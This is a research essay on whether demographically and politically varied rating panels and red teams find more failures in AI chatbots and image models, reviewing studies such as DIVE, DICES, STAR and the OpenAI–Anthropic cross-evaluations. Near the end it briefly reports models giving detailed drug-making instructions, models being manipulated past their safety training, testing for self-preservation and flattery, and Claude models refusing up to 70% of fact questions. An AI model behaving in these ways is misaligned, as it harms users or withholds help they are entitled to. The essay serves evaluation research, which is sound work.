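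Outsiders can read a written standard and object to it. In 2021, for example, a whistleblower shared the 300 pages of guidelines that Facebook's moderators used. A single verdict is harder to object to, because raters usually record the label but not the rule behind it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that they record both, so that a reviewer could trace each decision to a rule.

Aroyo and Welty, however, found that increasingly precise guidelines removed disagreement without improving quality, because raters had to make choices they might not believe in. Under one set of guidelines for labelling news text, raters had to treat geographic relations as static, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the chaos in the capital counted as placing her in the capital.

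The experts who would write a standard may not agree on one either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), on safety testing of AI for mental health, traces experts' disagreements to the different frameworks and norms they apply. More training would probably not make these experts agree, though an employer could require everyone to use one framework. Röttger and colleagues concede that any guidelines have gaps, which raters fill with their own judgement, and therefore recommend a varied group even for prescriptive work.

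### Mistakes, vague rules and different values

How much a written standard can achieve depends on why raters disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) separates three causes. Raters may misunderstand the task or carry it out badly, which calls for better training and quality control. The rule may be vague, which calls for rewriting it. Or raters may hold different values, in which case the developer has to consider how to accommodate them. Majority voting treats all three causes alike, so it can override a minority with a real grievance as easily as a few raters who misread the instructions.

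Mistakes seem to cause only a minority of the disagreements in preference data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two public datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples. The analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements purely to error.

Sorting individual cases is harder. Asking raters to explain themselves takes time, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each rater's rules from the verdicts. They first have a language model note what each conversation contains, such as a user asking for advice or a chatbot changing the subject. For each rater, they then fit a short list of rules that predicts which conversations the rater will mark as unsafe. One rule might predict an unsafe verdict when a conversation contains a false claim and the chatbot changes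 the subject. They compare each rater's list with one fitted to the verdicts of safety experts.

As a check, the researchers told one AI rater to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules recovered the difference. The rules also correctly predicted 71 to 83% of the verdicts of five ordinary AI raters on replies about drugs and weapons. That leaves many verdicts unexplained, and the researchers expect human raters to disagree more than AI raters do.

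They then applied the method to 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. Some raters had marked a conversation as unsafe whenever the user wrote something harmful, even if the chatbot responded well. The researchers classed this as a mistake because the instructions were to judge only the chatbot. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject without correcting the user, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had marked these replies as safe, but the policy didn't cover either case, so the researchers attributed the disagreement to the policy. They attributed other disagreements to values. For instance, after a user argued that the Earth is flat, a chatbot spoke warmly of nature and mentioned Mount Everest. Raters aged about 28 to 43 tended to find this reply unsafe, while older raters tended to accept it.

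The method finds a pattern in a rater's verdicts, but not the reason for it. A rater who condemns the whole conversation may have misread the instructions, or may think that a chatbot should not stay friendly with such a user. As Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, it is also hard to tell whether raters disagree because a rule is vague or because their values differ. If a developer clarifies the rule by stating that changing the subject is good enough, raters who think that silence condones a harmful remark will still think so, but their flags will now count as mistakes.

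Other researchers look at the data as a whole or at the wording of the rules. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical check on whether a task behaves as if it had one shared answer or as if individuals differed systematically. Combining the verdicts makes sense in the first case, but in the second the developer should keep them separate. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) separates unclear instructions, which an organiser can fix, from unclear content like the sentence about typhus. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows two methods from law: revising rules that people interpret differently, and limiting how anyone may interpret them, as courts do.

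An easier test might be to add detailed guidelines and see how much disagreement disappears. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, pairs of raters using their own judgement disagreed about 26% of the time, compared with about 6% for pairs given detailed guidelines. But the drop does not prove that vagueness caused most of the disagreement, because raters given guidelines are also expected to set aside their differing values. It would help to ask each rater separately whether an output breaks the rule and whether it should be allowed.

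### Red paint over a sleeping man

One image that Rastogi and colleagues used came from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping". In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) examined the comments that raters left. Asked why the picture might be harmful, raters chose violence 28 times and "not harmful" four times. Several thought the paint looked like blood. One wrote that some people might see violence, but that the description called it paint and the picture needed context.

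Under the descriptive scheme, the differing answers are themselves the result. Most raters see violence, a few don't, and the developer has to decide how many objections are enough to block an image. Raters also described harms in their comments that the rating form left out. Across all the images, they mentioned fear more often than any other emotion, 233 times, but the form had no category for it.

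Under the prescriptive scheme, suppose the rule bans pictures of serious injury. One policy rater passes the image because paint is not an injury, and another flags it because the man appears to be covered in blood. Their supervisor notices that the rule doesn't specify whether to consider the prompt, and adds a line telling raters to judge the picture alone. Nearly everyone will then flag it. If the supervisor had told them to trust the prompt instead, nearly everyone would have passed it, and the agreement score would have been just as high.

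Aroyo and her colleagues could argue that the 28 answers are the best available reason to judge the picture alone, and that a supervisor who never asked ordinary viewers might have chosen the other rule. A defender of written standards could reply that the supervisor may consult anyone before writing the rule. Once it is written, similar images get the same treatment, and people who dislike the rule can read it and complain.

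Opposed reviewers would probably look for other evidence. The image came from a public contest in which people tried to get unsafe pictures out of image models. A critic of the model could test whether asking for paint is an easy way to get images of blood from a model that refuses to draw it. A reviewer on the developer's side could look for artists and film-makers who really do want paint. Either finding might change the rule, but neither rating scheme requires anyone to look for such evidence.

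### Where the three views disagree

Part of this dispute is about who should have the authority to set the standard, which no experiment can settle. The rest is about facts. A panel can miss failures for several reasons at once, so the main disagreement is over which reasons are most common and which remedy catches the most failures for the money.

| Disputed point | Opposed interests | Many outlooks | One standard |
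|---|---|---|---|
| Why panels miss failures | Nobody gains by finding or reporting them | Members share the same blind spots | The rule is vague, or raters apply it badly |
| When agreement is good evidence | Someone with a reason to object looked hard and found nothing | People with very different outlooks reached the same verdict | Trained raters applied the same rule separately |
| What the extra flags from a mixed panel mostly are | Real failures and exaggerations, which opponents can sort out | Real harms that other people overlooked | Personal dislikes and misread instructions |
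| Who finds failures that nobody foresaw | People who profit from finding them | People whom the failures would hurt | Specialists, who then extend the rule |
| How best to spend more money | Pay each side to search | Recruit people with other outlooks | Improve the guidelines and the training |

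## Do raters of different backgrounds and politics flag different failures?

If mixed panels catch more failures, people from different groups should object to different outputs. The most detailed evidence comes from DIVE, a collection of 1,000 prompts and AI-generated images. Rastogi and colleagues found that policy raters passed many biased images in it that 637 recruits thought harmful. They also compared the recruits with one another, which better tests whether a panel's make-up matters.

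### Images that one group flags and others pass

The recruits formed 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities (Black, East Asian, Latinx, South Asian and White). Contestants had submitted all the images as unsafe, and the researchers classed 450 of them as biased, 300 as sexually explicit and 250 as violent. Each recruit scored about 50 images from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), first for how harmful they found the image and then for how harmful they thought other people would find it. Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.24.

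The groups differed, but not by much. When a Black rater and a White rater scored images on the same topic, the Black rater gave the higher score about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure was 55% for women against men, and 50.3% for the youngest raters against the oldest. The gaps shrank when raters considered harm to other people rather than to themselves. For harm to themselves, Black raters gave an average score of 1.20 and White raters 0.77. For harm to others, the averages were 1.35 and 1.15, which is about half the gap, although we can't tell from the averages whether White raters had the right images in mind.

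The researchers simulated small panels to see how often such differences would change a verdict. They drew five ratings of an image from one group, such as South Asian raters, and five from everyone else. Each set of five flagged the image if its average score was above a threshold. They repeated the draw 100 times and counted the images that the group's five flagged and the other five passed in at least half the draws. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 of the 450 biased images (5 to 6%) that the others passed by this measure. White raters tended to pass 17 biased images that the others flagged. Women flagged 9 to 14 images of each type that men passed, and also flagged most of the images that men flagged.

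The "everybody else" panels that passed the 24 to 28 images were themselves a mixture of four ethnicities, and the panels that flagged the images were uniform, so this result doesn't show that mixed panels catch more. Adding one South Asian member to a mixed panel might not have helped. If the threshold is 2, and she gives an image 4 while her four colleagues each give it 1, the average is 1.6 and the panel passes the image. A panel that averages its scores can easily lose a single objection, however strong. The simulation supports mixing most clearly in the comparison with all-White panels, which missed the 17 images.

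Luck probably accounts for some of these images. If two pools are equally likely to flag an image, the first will flag it while the second passes it in at most a quarter of draws, so requiring this result in half the draws rules out chance in the draws themselves. But the result could still depend on who happened to rate the image. About 32 people rated each one, only about six of them South Asian, and all 100 draws came from the same six. Repeating the simulation with random groups of six raters would show how many images luck alone can produce.

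Some groups may also be quicker to object. The three ethnic groups with 24 to 28 extra flags for bias gave the three highest average scores for harm to others. If they rank the images in the same order as everyone else and only score them higher, another group could flag the same images by lowering its threshold, without changing its members.

Higher scores seem to explain more of the difference for some groups than for others. South Asian raters ranked the images much as other people did, so their extra flags may come mostly from scoring images higher. Black raters' rankings differed more from other groups'. Black raters under 44 also agreed with one another more than with everyone else (alphas of 0.31 to 0.33, compared with about 0.24). A White panel with a lower threshold would probably not reproduce Black raters' verdicts.

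The images in DIVE were unusually divisive. In the original contest, all five policy raters agreed with the contestant that an image was unsafe in 44% of cases, but such images make up only 5.5% of DIVE. The recruits all lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. They had also agreed in advance to see harmful content, which leaves out many of the people most likely to object to it. The policy raters, whose backgrounds nobody recorded, flagged 24% of the images by majority vote.

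### Raters in India and the United States

DICES, the dataset Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built to study chatbot safety, includes 990 conversations rated by 119 people in India and the United States. Each conversation has about 52 ratings. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* reanalyses it alongside seven other datasets. The researchers looked through 1,062 datasets, and only these eight recorded both where the raters came from and their demographics.

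They sorted the raters' countries into four quadrants, using the scales from traditional to secular values and from security to self-expression. For each item, they estimated the probability H that most people in a quadrant would call it unsafe. They then calculated the probability that only one quadrant would do so:

S = H(this quadrant) × [1 − H(second)] × [1 − H(third)] × [1 − H(fourth)],

leaving out any quadrant with too few ratings. If S was above 0.5, they called the item culturally sensitive. One such item was a comment that the Catholic Church needed to wise up. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries objected to it, and none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. Starting with no opinion about how many people would object, five flags out of five give an H of 0.98, and none out of eight gives 0.002. For these two quadrants, S is therefore about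 0.98.

About 10% of items qualified in most of the collections. In DICES, 130 conversations (13%) qualified. Only Indian raters objected to 107 of these, and only American raters objected to 23. An all-American panel would therefore have passed 107 conversations that most Indian raters probably considered unsafe. The imbalance suggests that Indian raters were generally quicker to object, but that wouldn't explain why only Americans objected to the other 23.

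The 10% figure depends heavily on the cut-off, and fell to about 3% when the researchers required S to be above 0.7. They also accepted quadrants with as few as three ratings of an item, so chance differences between raters can be mistaken for cultural ones. If two of three raters flag an item in one quadrant and none of three does in another, S is about 0.64, which is enough for the item to count as culturally sensitive. Even if every rater in both quadrants had the same one-in-three chance of flagging an item, about 19% of items with three ratings per quadrant would qualify. The DICES result is more trustworthy because raters in both countries supplied many more ratings of each conversation.

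### Democrats, Republicans and independents

Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, examined how Americans of different parties judged human-written comments. In one dataset, raters judged 2,338 comments on YouTube videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC for offensiveness. In the other, raters judged 5,000 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan for toxicity. The table gives chance-corrected agreement, on the same scale as alpha, within each political group and between its members and everyone else.

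| Group | YouTube: own group | YouTube: others | Social media: own group | Social media: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Republicans | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Independents | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Party did not determine what people found offensive. Democrats and independents agreed only slightly more with their own group than with outsiders, and Republicans agreed slightly less with theirs. An all-Republican panel would therefore disagree about as much as a mixed one. People also did not always object most to attacks on their own side. For example, one comment claimed that Democrats would soon count abortions as covid deaths. Two thirds of the Democrats who rated it found it offensive, compared with 78% of the Republicans and all the independents.

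The YouTube raters also guessed how people in other political groups would react, a method called vicarious annotation. Republicans agreed with one another more when guessing for other groups than when answering for themselves. But independents predicted Democrats' answers better than Republicans did, and they predicted Republicans' answers better than Democrats did. Republicans seem to have shared an idea of Democrats that wasn't especially accurate. If an organiser can't recruit from one party, an independent may be a better stand-in than a member of the opposing party.

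Raters' politics could also affect how they understand a text before they judge it. *Whose truth is it anyway?* (van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues, 2025) tested this on about 2,000 people each in the Netherlands and the United States. Participants read statements by political parties and said whether the party was for or against a policy. Some statements were clear, such as Republicans saying that immigration should be more difficult. Others were vague, such as Republicans saying that many immigrants are crossing the border.

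On clear statements, the distance between the reader's politics and the party's had almost no effect on accuracy. Results for vague statements were mixed. When only "no stance" counted as correct, Dutch readers far from the party were about ten percentage points more accurate than those close to it. When readers were allowed to infer a position, American readers far from the party were about five points less accurate. Most people read a position into the vague statements whatever their own politics, and hiding the party's name reduced the share who did so only from 85% to 80%.

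This gives some support to people who favour one written standard. If a chatbot's answer is clear and raters are asked what it means, a panel drawn from one party should do about as well as a mixed one. But raters who agree about what a chatbot said on immigration can still disagree about whether it should have said it.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall showed 10,007 Americans anonymous answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics and asked which way the answers leaned. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models were significantly biased towards Democratic views. Stanford's business school reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the slant people perceived,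 especially among Republicans.

The researchers ran the test again on major models released by late summer 2025. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* (2025) reports that Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did in each model, though Democrats also saw it in three of the five. If slant is a failure, an all-Democratic panel would have caught it in those three models. It is harder to say whether that panel would have missed a failure in the other two, because Hall argues that contested political questions have no objectively correct answer. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave much higher quality ratings to answers that seemed unslanted.

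### Which traits predict a verdict

An organiser who wants varied verdicts has to decide which traits to recruit for. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values* offers one way to compare them, by treating each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's harshness + item's severity + remainder.

On average, age, gender and, where available, ethnicity explained about 5% of the variation in harshness, and so did cultural region. In six of the eight collections, region improved the predictions even after allowing for demographics. DIVE was one of the exceptions, probably because its raters all lived in two similar countries. Roughly nine tenths of the variation remained unexplained.

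This method can also miss differences in which items each group flags. Suppose young raters object to ten images and old raters to ten different ones. Both groups are equally harsh, so age appears to explain nothing, even though a panel of either group alone would miss half of what the two flag between them. A better analysis would also test whether a trait matters more for some items than for others.

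For *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. A language model had written each request in eleven versions, from harmless to plainly harmful, and the researchers kept mostly borderline ones. In one of the most divisive requests, the user asked which objects the academic literature mentions most often in cases of self-harm. The researchers also recorded 10 demographic facts about each rater and 21 psychological measures, including moral values, empathy and familiarity with AI.

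Features of the request, such as whether it involved harm to a child, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the researchers let the effect of one trait depend on another, for instance by allowing politics to matter more for people who had experienced abuse online. These percentages are shares of all the variation, including differences between requests, so they aren't comparable with the 5% figures for harshness.

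People who had experienced more abuse online or used social media more gave higher scores. Men, liberals and people with more education gave lower scores. Race, religion and income were not useful predictors by themselves, though race and politics had small effects on how much weight people gave to harm to children.

DIVE, by contrast, found larger differences by ethnicity than by age or gender. The material being rated may explain this. Nearly half of DIVE's images concerned bias, while Li and colleagues spread their requests evenly over many kinds of harm. Li and colleagues' raters also judged users' requests, whereas DIVE's judged the model's output.

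A person's ratings of some requests predicted their other ratings better than a summary of their values did. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 requests, and it predicted that person's other 50 ratings with an average error of about 20 points out of 100. The error was 23 points when GPT-4.1 had only a short profile of the person's values, which it had written from the same ratings, and 25 points with the average ratings of all participants. This comparison did not directly test demographics, and an error of 20 points is still large.

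An organiser could use this result to recruit people whose verdicts differ, rather than choosing them by ethnicity or party. She could have each candidate rate the same 100 outputs, which would cost about $45 per candidate at the rate DIVE's recruits earned, about 45 cents an image. This method would also favour careless raters, because their verdicts differ from everyone's, so she would need to repeat some items and drop people who contradict themselves.

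### Training a model on one group's ratings

Because developers train models on ratings, a panel's make-up can also affect how a model behaves. Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. Participants read an unfiltered chatbot's replies to prompts about gender and rated them for toxicity, stereotyping, sensitivity, emotional awareness and helpfulness.

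Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did. But neither politics nor ethnicity had a significant effect on average ratings for toxicity or stereotyping, the two qualities closest to a failure. Liberal and conservative panels would probably have flagged similar numbers of replies as toxic, though not necessarily the same ones. Liberals also disagreed a good deal among themselves about toxicity (alpha of 0.39), as did conservatives (0.33).

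The researchers then trained separate versions of seven fairly small models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored nearly 5 points higher than those trained on Black participants'. The liberal and conservative versions did not differ significantly in toxicity.

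These differences are small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings cut toxicity by 24 points compared with no training, about seven times the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. How the researchers combined conflicting ratings also had a larger effect than the raters' gender.

Conservatives rated the original replies as more emotionally aware than liberals did, yet the models trained on conservatives' ratings scored lower on emotional awareness than those trained on liberals' ratings. Perhaps generous raters mark fewer replies as poor, which gives a model less to learn from. The scoring, done by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, may also have contributed. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but if its scores for emotional awareness are closer to liberals' judgements than to conservatives', it will rate the models trained on liberals' ratings higher than conservative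 users might. Hall, writing about political slant, warns that AI ratings frequently differ from those of ordinary Americans.

### Whose verdict counts as correct

Counting the failures a panel misses requires a reference verdict, and the choice of reference can decide the result. Suppose a chatbot tells a joke that relies on an ethnic insult. Of 100 raters, the 20 who belong to the insulted group object, and the other 80 see nothing wrong. If the reference is the majority's view, or a written policy that doesn't cover the insult, the joke is acceptable and the 20 have raised a false alarm. But if a joke counts as a failure whenever most members of any one group object, the 80 have missed a failure.

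Whether DIVE's Black raters seem to be good judges also depends on whether the reference comes from the recruits as a whole or from the policy. Their rankings matched other recruits' less closely than most did, but their verdicts on biased images were relatively close to the policy raters'.

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, propose a method that can evaluate raters against either a written policy or the crowd's view. To represent the policy, they use the verdicts of raters trained on it. To represent the crowd, they use the answers of everyone except the people they are evaluating, so that nobody is compared with their own answers.

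A good rater must meet two conditions. Let S be her score for an item, and let U be 1 if the item is a violation according to the reference and 0 if it isn't. First, a violation should be more likely at higher scores, so P(U = 1 | S = s) should rise as s rises. Second, violations should receive high scores at least as often as acceptable items do, so P(S ≥ s | U = 1) should be at least P(S ≥ s | U = 0) for every score s. A rater who is one point harsher than her colleagues can still meet both conditions, so the conditions help separate harshness from poor judgement.

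The same method would make DIVE's comparison between recruits and policy raters fairer. One could set aside five of the recruits who saw an image, then judge both them and the five policy raters against the remaining recruits. The five recruits could then miss failures too, which is impossible when all the recruits define the right answer. They would still have some advantage, because they answered the same question about harm as the remaining recruits, while the policy raters applied a rulebook.

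Leaving out the rater being evaluated does little for the 20 who recognised the insult, because the other 19 are still a minority. Mishra and colleagues also assume that every item has a true severity that pushes all raters' scores in the same direction. That seems reasonable for violent images, but less so for a chatbot's attempt to comfort a grieving user, where more religious language could make a reply better for a believer and worse for an atheist. They suggest applying the method separately to each dimension of harm when there are several, but the believer and the atheist disagree about which direction is worse on the same dimension.

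For some failures, raters can be tested against a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. A tester can insert a wrong drug dose or an invented statistic into an otherwise good answer and count how many raters notice it. This works poorly for insults and stereotypes, where much of the harm lies in how people react.

None of the studies described here varied a panel's politics and counted how many known failures of an AI system each panel caught. Ali and colleagues come closest, but they tested the trained models, not the panels' ability to find errors. A direct test might use 1,000 chatbot answers on political topics, with 25 invented statistics that favour Democratic positions and 25 that favour Republican ones. All-Democratic, all-Republican and mixed panels of the same size would check the same answers for the same pay.

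If partisans mostly notice errors that hurt their own side, each uniform panel would miss many of the 25 errors that favour its side, and a mixed panel should do better at the same false alarm rate. The Dutch and American experiments give some reason to expect smaller differences, since politics barely affected how people read clear statements. But those readers only had to say what a party meant, so they had no reason to check whether the statement was true.

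## Do red teams of different make-up find different failures?

Red teamers, unlike raters, have to think of the questions. Suppose a chatbot gives people with diabetes unsafe advice about fasting during Ramadan. Most doctors would recognise the mistake, whatever their religion. But a red team with no Muslim members might never ask about fasting, and then no doctor would see the answer. Make-up could therefore matter more for red teams than for raters, whose verdicts differ only modestly between demographic groups.

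Background could also matter less, because an organiser can tell the team to ask about Ramadan. It should help most when people choose their own questions.

### An early crowd and what it overlooked

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 workers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They asked the workers to make Anthropic's chatbots behave badly. The workers chose their own topics and made 38,961 attempts.

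Of the 115 workers who answered a survey, 82% were White and 64% had a degree. Three were Asian and one was Hispanic. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not check whether people of different backgrounds tried different things. About 50 workers made about 80% of the attempts, so the make-up of the whole crowd may not reflect who made most of them.

The workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, and some submitted slight variations of one request to get through more tasks. The models were trained partly on computer code, yet nobody in the crowd tried to get them to write harmful code. Anthropic's staff, who tested the models informally, found successful kinds of attack that the crowd never tried. In this case, knowing how the models worked may have helped more than having many testers.

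People also disagreed about which attacks had worked. The researchers did not define "harmful". Each worker scored their own success from 0 to 4, and three reviewers then scored a sample of 1,000 attempts. Agreement among the four was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32, or 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scores to yes or no. Leaving out the worker's own score raised the yes-or-no figure to 0.55. So a mixed team that reports more successes than a uniform one may have found more failures, or its members may just count more answers as failures.

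### Matching attackers to the harms they look for

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of background more directly. In January 2024, 225 people in the United States held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, following instructions that a program had assembled. Each set of instructions specified a rule to make the chatbot break, how hard to push, and a purpose to pretend to have, such as looking for entertainment. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, it also specified a target, such as Black women. Participants chose only the topic.

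For each targeted group, members carried out half the attacks and outsiders the other half. Two other people then judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule. These judges normally belonged to the targeted group, but the researchers also collected some judgements from outsiders for comparison.

| Measure | Members of the targeted group | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged that the chatbot broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
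| Judged that it broke the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if membership made no difference. Only the gap in judging hate speech is clearly more than chance. (For the two rules combined, Weidinger and colleagues report that members flagged 45% of conversations. They give outsiders' rate as 30% in one place and 39% in another, and neither fits with 41% for each rule.)

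Without an outside standard, we can't tell whether the members' extra flags for hate speech were correct. But harsher scoring doesn't seem to explain all of them, because each group flagged some things that the other let through. Members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when a user said something prejudiced and the chatbot failed to challenge it, and they were more willing to let through an answer that came with a disclaimer.

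The attackers' results are less encouraging for matching, since members broke the assigned rule no more often than outsiders did. But the instructions specified which rule to attack and which group to target, so an outsider who might never have thought of testing for stereotypes about Hispanic women was told to do so. The experiment therefore shows little about who would have thought of it unprompted. Members and outsiders could also succeed equally often but find different failures, if they bring up different stereotypes.

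The last two rows of the table offer weak evidence of this. If the attacks that broke any rule include those that broke the assigned one, 15% of members' attacks broke only an unassigned rule, compared with 6% of outsiders'. Breaking an unassigned rule depends more on where the attacker takes the conversation, and background would be most likely to help with that. Weidinger and colleagues did not test this gap, so it is more a reason for another experiment than a finding.

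The instructions did spread the attacks fairly evenly over the target groups, except where the researchers could not recruit enough non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men. The even spread also revealed that the chatbot was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about White men. Neither race nor gender alone made a clear difference, so separate tests for each could have missed this failure.

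To see what the instructions left out, the researchers sorted conversations from four sources into 20 topics: STAR, Anthropic's 2022 crowd, a public contest at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023, and real conversations that users had flagged as bad. About 44% of the flagged conversations concerned ordinary advice or software and images, compared with less than 1.5% in each of the three red-teaming collections. This gap may be partly because users flag useless answers as well as harmful ones, and because STAR's attackers could not upload files. Even so, a more diverse team with the same instructions would probably have left much the same gap.

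STAR also changed how judges' disagreements were settled. Two judges explained their verdicts, and if the verdicts were at least two steps apart on a four-step scale, a third person, the arbitrator, read both explanations and gave another verdict. In one conversation, the chatbot reminded a user who had complained of racism that not all White women are racist. One judge objected to the chatbot linking racism to race and gender at all. The arbitrator accepted the general point, but decided that the chatbot's remark acknowledged the user's experience and rejected the stereotype.

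Arbitrators usually agreed partly with each side, and their reasons helped identify where the rules were vague, such as on whether a story containing a stereotype "promotes" it. Alpha across all the verdicts was 0.50, so people still disagreed about as much as Anthropic's reviewers had. The researchers did not measure whether arbitration made the final verdicts more accurate.

Judging took 1,622 hours and attacking took 1,614, so about half of the labour in a project like this goes into the task where matching made a measurable difference. The later DIVE project compared more groups of judges but did not compare the people who had obtained the images. Other recent work replaces the attackers with software.

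### Specialists, crowds and automated attackers

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, looked at six exercises, five run by AI developers and one held at DEF CON. The attackers were specialists the developer had picked, members of the public, or language models.

Members of the public usually had 30 to 50 minutes per task, so they concentrated on failures that were quick to produce. Specialists had more time, and two developers reported testing for six or seven months before release. Specialists can also judge answers that a crowd can't. Some of Anthropic's crowd workers asked about explosives and illegal drugs, but the researchers weren't sure that the workers knew enough to assess the replies. Specialists can miss other failures, though, because a developer that worries about national security will recruit people who look for threats to national security.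 Feffer and colleagues found no exercise that gave a crowd open-ended instructions and plenty of time, which might have shown whether crowds overlook difficult failures because they lack the ability or because they run out of time.

Developers disclose too little for anyone to compare these teams properly. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful answers, and only one led to a published full set of attacks. None came with a complete account of its cost. All six found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, but none led the developer to cancel a release. There is also no agreement about who should do the red-teaming.

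The survey also covers 104 research papers. Of these, 69 deal only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 deal only with harms that nearly everyone recognises, such as a model revealing private information. A team's make-up can change what it looks for with either kind of harm, but it can change what the team counts as a failure only when people define the harm differently.

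Automated attackers can make far more attempts than people. Ganguli and colleagues report that an early automated attacker got a chatbot to insult particular groups, reveal personal information and leak its training data, harms similar to those their own crowd found. But a second program usually has to classify the answers as harmful or harmless, and it detects only the kinds of harm in its training examples.

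An automated attacker can also lose variety as it learns. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained one language model to attack another while the second learned to refuse. The attacker earned a reward only when an attack succeeded. Tava tested it on 26 harmful requests, with eight attempts at each, and measured how much the attempts at each request differed in meaning.

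After 12 rounds of training, this distance had fallen by 37 to 39% in all three runs, while the share of requests on which the attacker's first attempt succeeded had risen from 4% or less to between 58 and 85%. The attempts also grew longer, and longer texts tend to look more alike on this measure. Adjusting for length reduces the loss of variety to around 30%. Bullwinkel and colleagues reported a similar loss earlier in 2026.

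The reward is a plausible explanation, although Tava did not train an attacker with a different reward for comparison. Suppose one kind of attempt works half the time and another a tenth of the time. An attacker rewarded only for success will come to favour the kind that works more often and may abandon the other, even if the other would expose a different weakness. Mechanical Turk workers who repeated one request had a similar incentive. Some researchers therefore also reward automated attackers for attempts that differ from earlier ones.

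That may preserve variety in how the attacker asks, but the attacker still works from a list of harmful requests someone else wrote. If unsafe advice about fasting isn't on the list, varying the wording won't reveal it.

| Team | Failures it tends to find | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Harms that take training to provoke or recognise | Harms outside the fields the developer chose |
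| Crowds | Prejudice, insults and bad advice that are quick to obtain | Harms that take time or expert knowledge |
| Automated attackers | Many versions of failures already on a list | Failures that are not on the list, or that the scoring program does not recognise |

### Rival developers as red teams

Rival developers can attack each other's models too. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, both relaxed some of their external safeguards so that the tests could run.

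OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were generally easier than its own o3 and o4-mini to manipulate into breaking their safety training. On questions meant to provoke invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and got more wrong. OpenAI credited the Claude models with recognising their own uncertainty, but said the refusals limited their usefulness. Whether a refusal or a wrong answer is the worse failure depends on the standard used, and each company has some reason to prefer the standard that suits its own models.

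Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, as Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports. The o3 model behaved best. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including giving detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). None of the models seemed seriously misaligned.

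It is hard to say how much of this was new to OpenAI. The company wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its own research priorities, though a company has some reason to say that it already knew about its weaknesses. It also found value in Anthropic's tests on subjects OpenAI had not prioritised, such as spirituality and whistleblowing. The evidence that Anthropic contributed new questions therefore seems clearer than the evidence that it found new failures.

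For one test, OpenAI also reused prompts that its red teamers had found by attacking OpenAI's own models, and replayed the same conversations to Claude. OpenAI acknowledges that Claude might have other weaknesses that these prompts don't expose. Replaying a test takes little effort and makes models easier to compare, but it leaves out the search for new failures, which is where a red team's membership matters.

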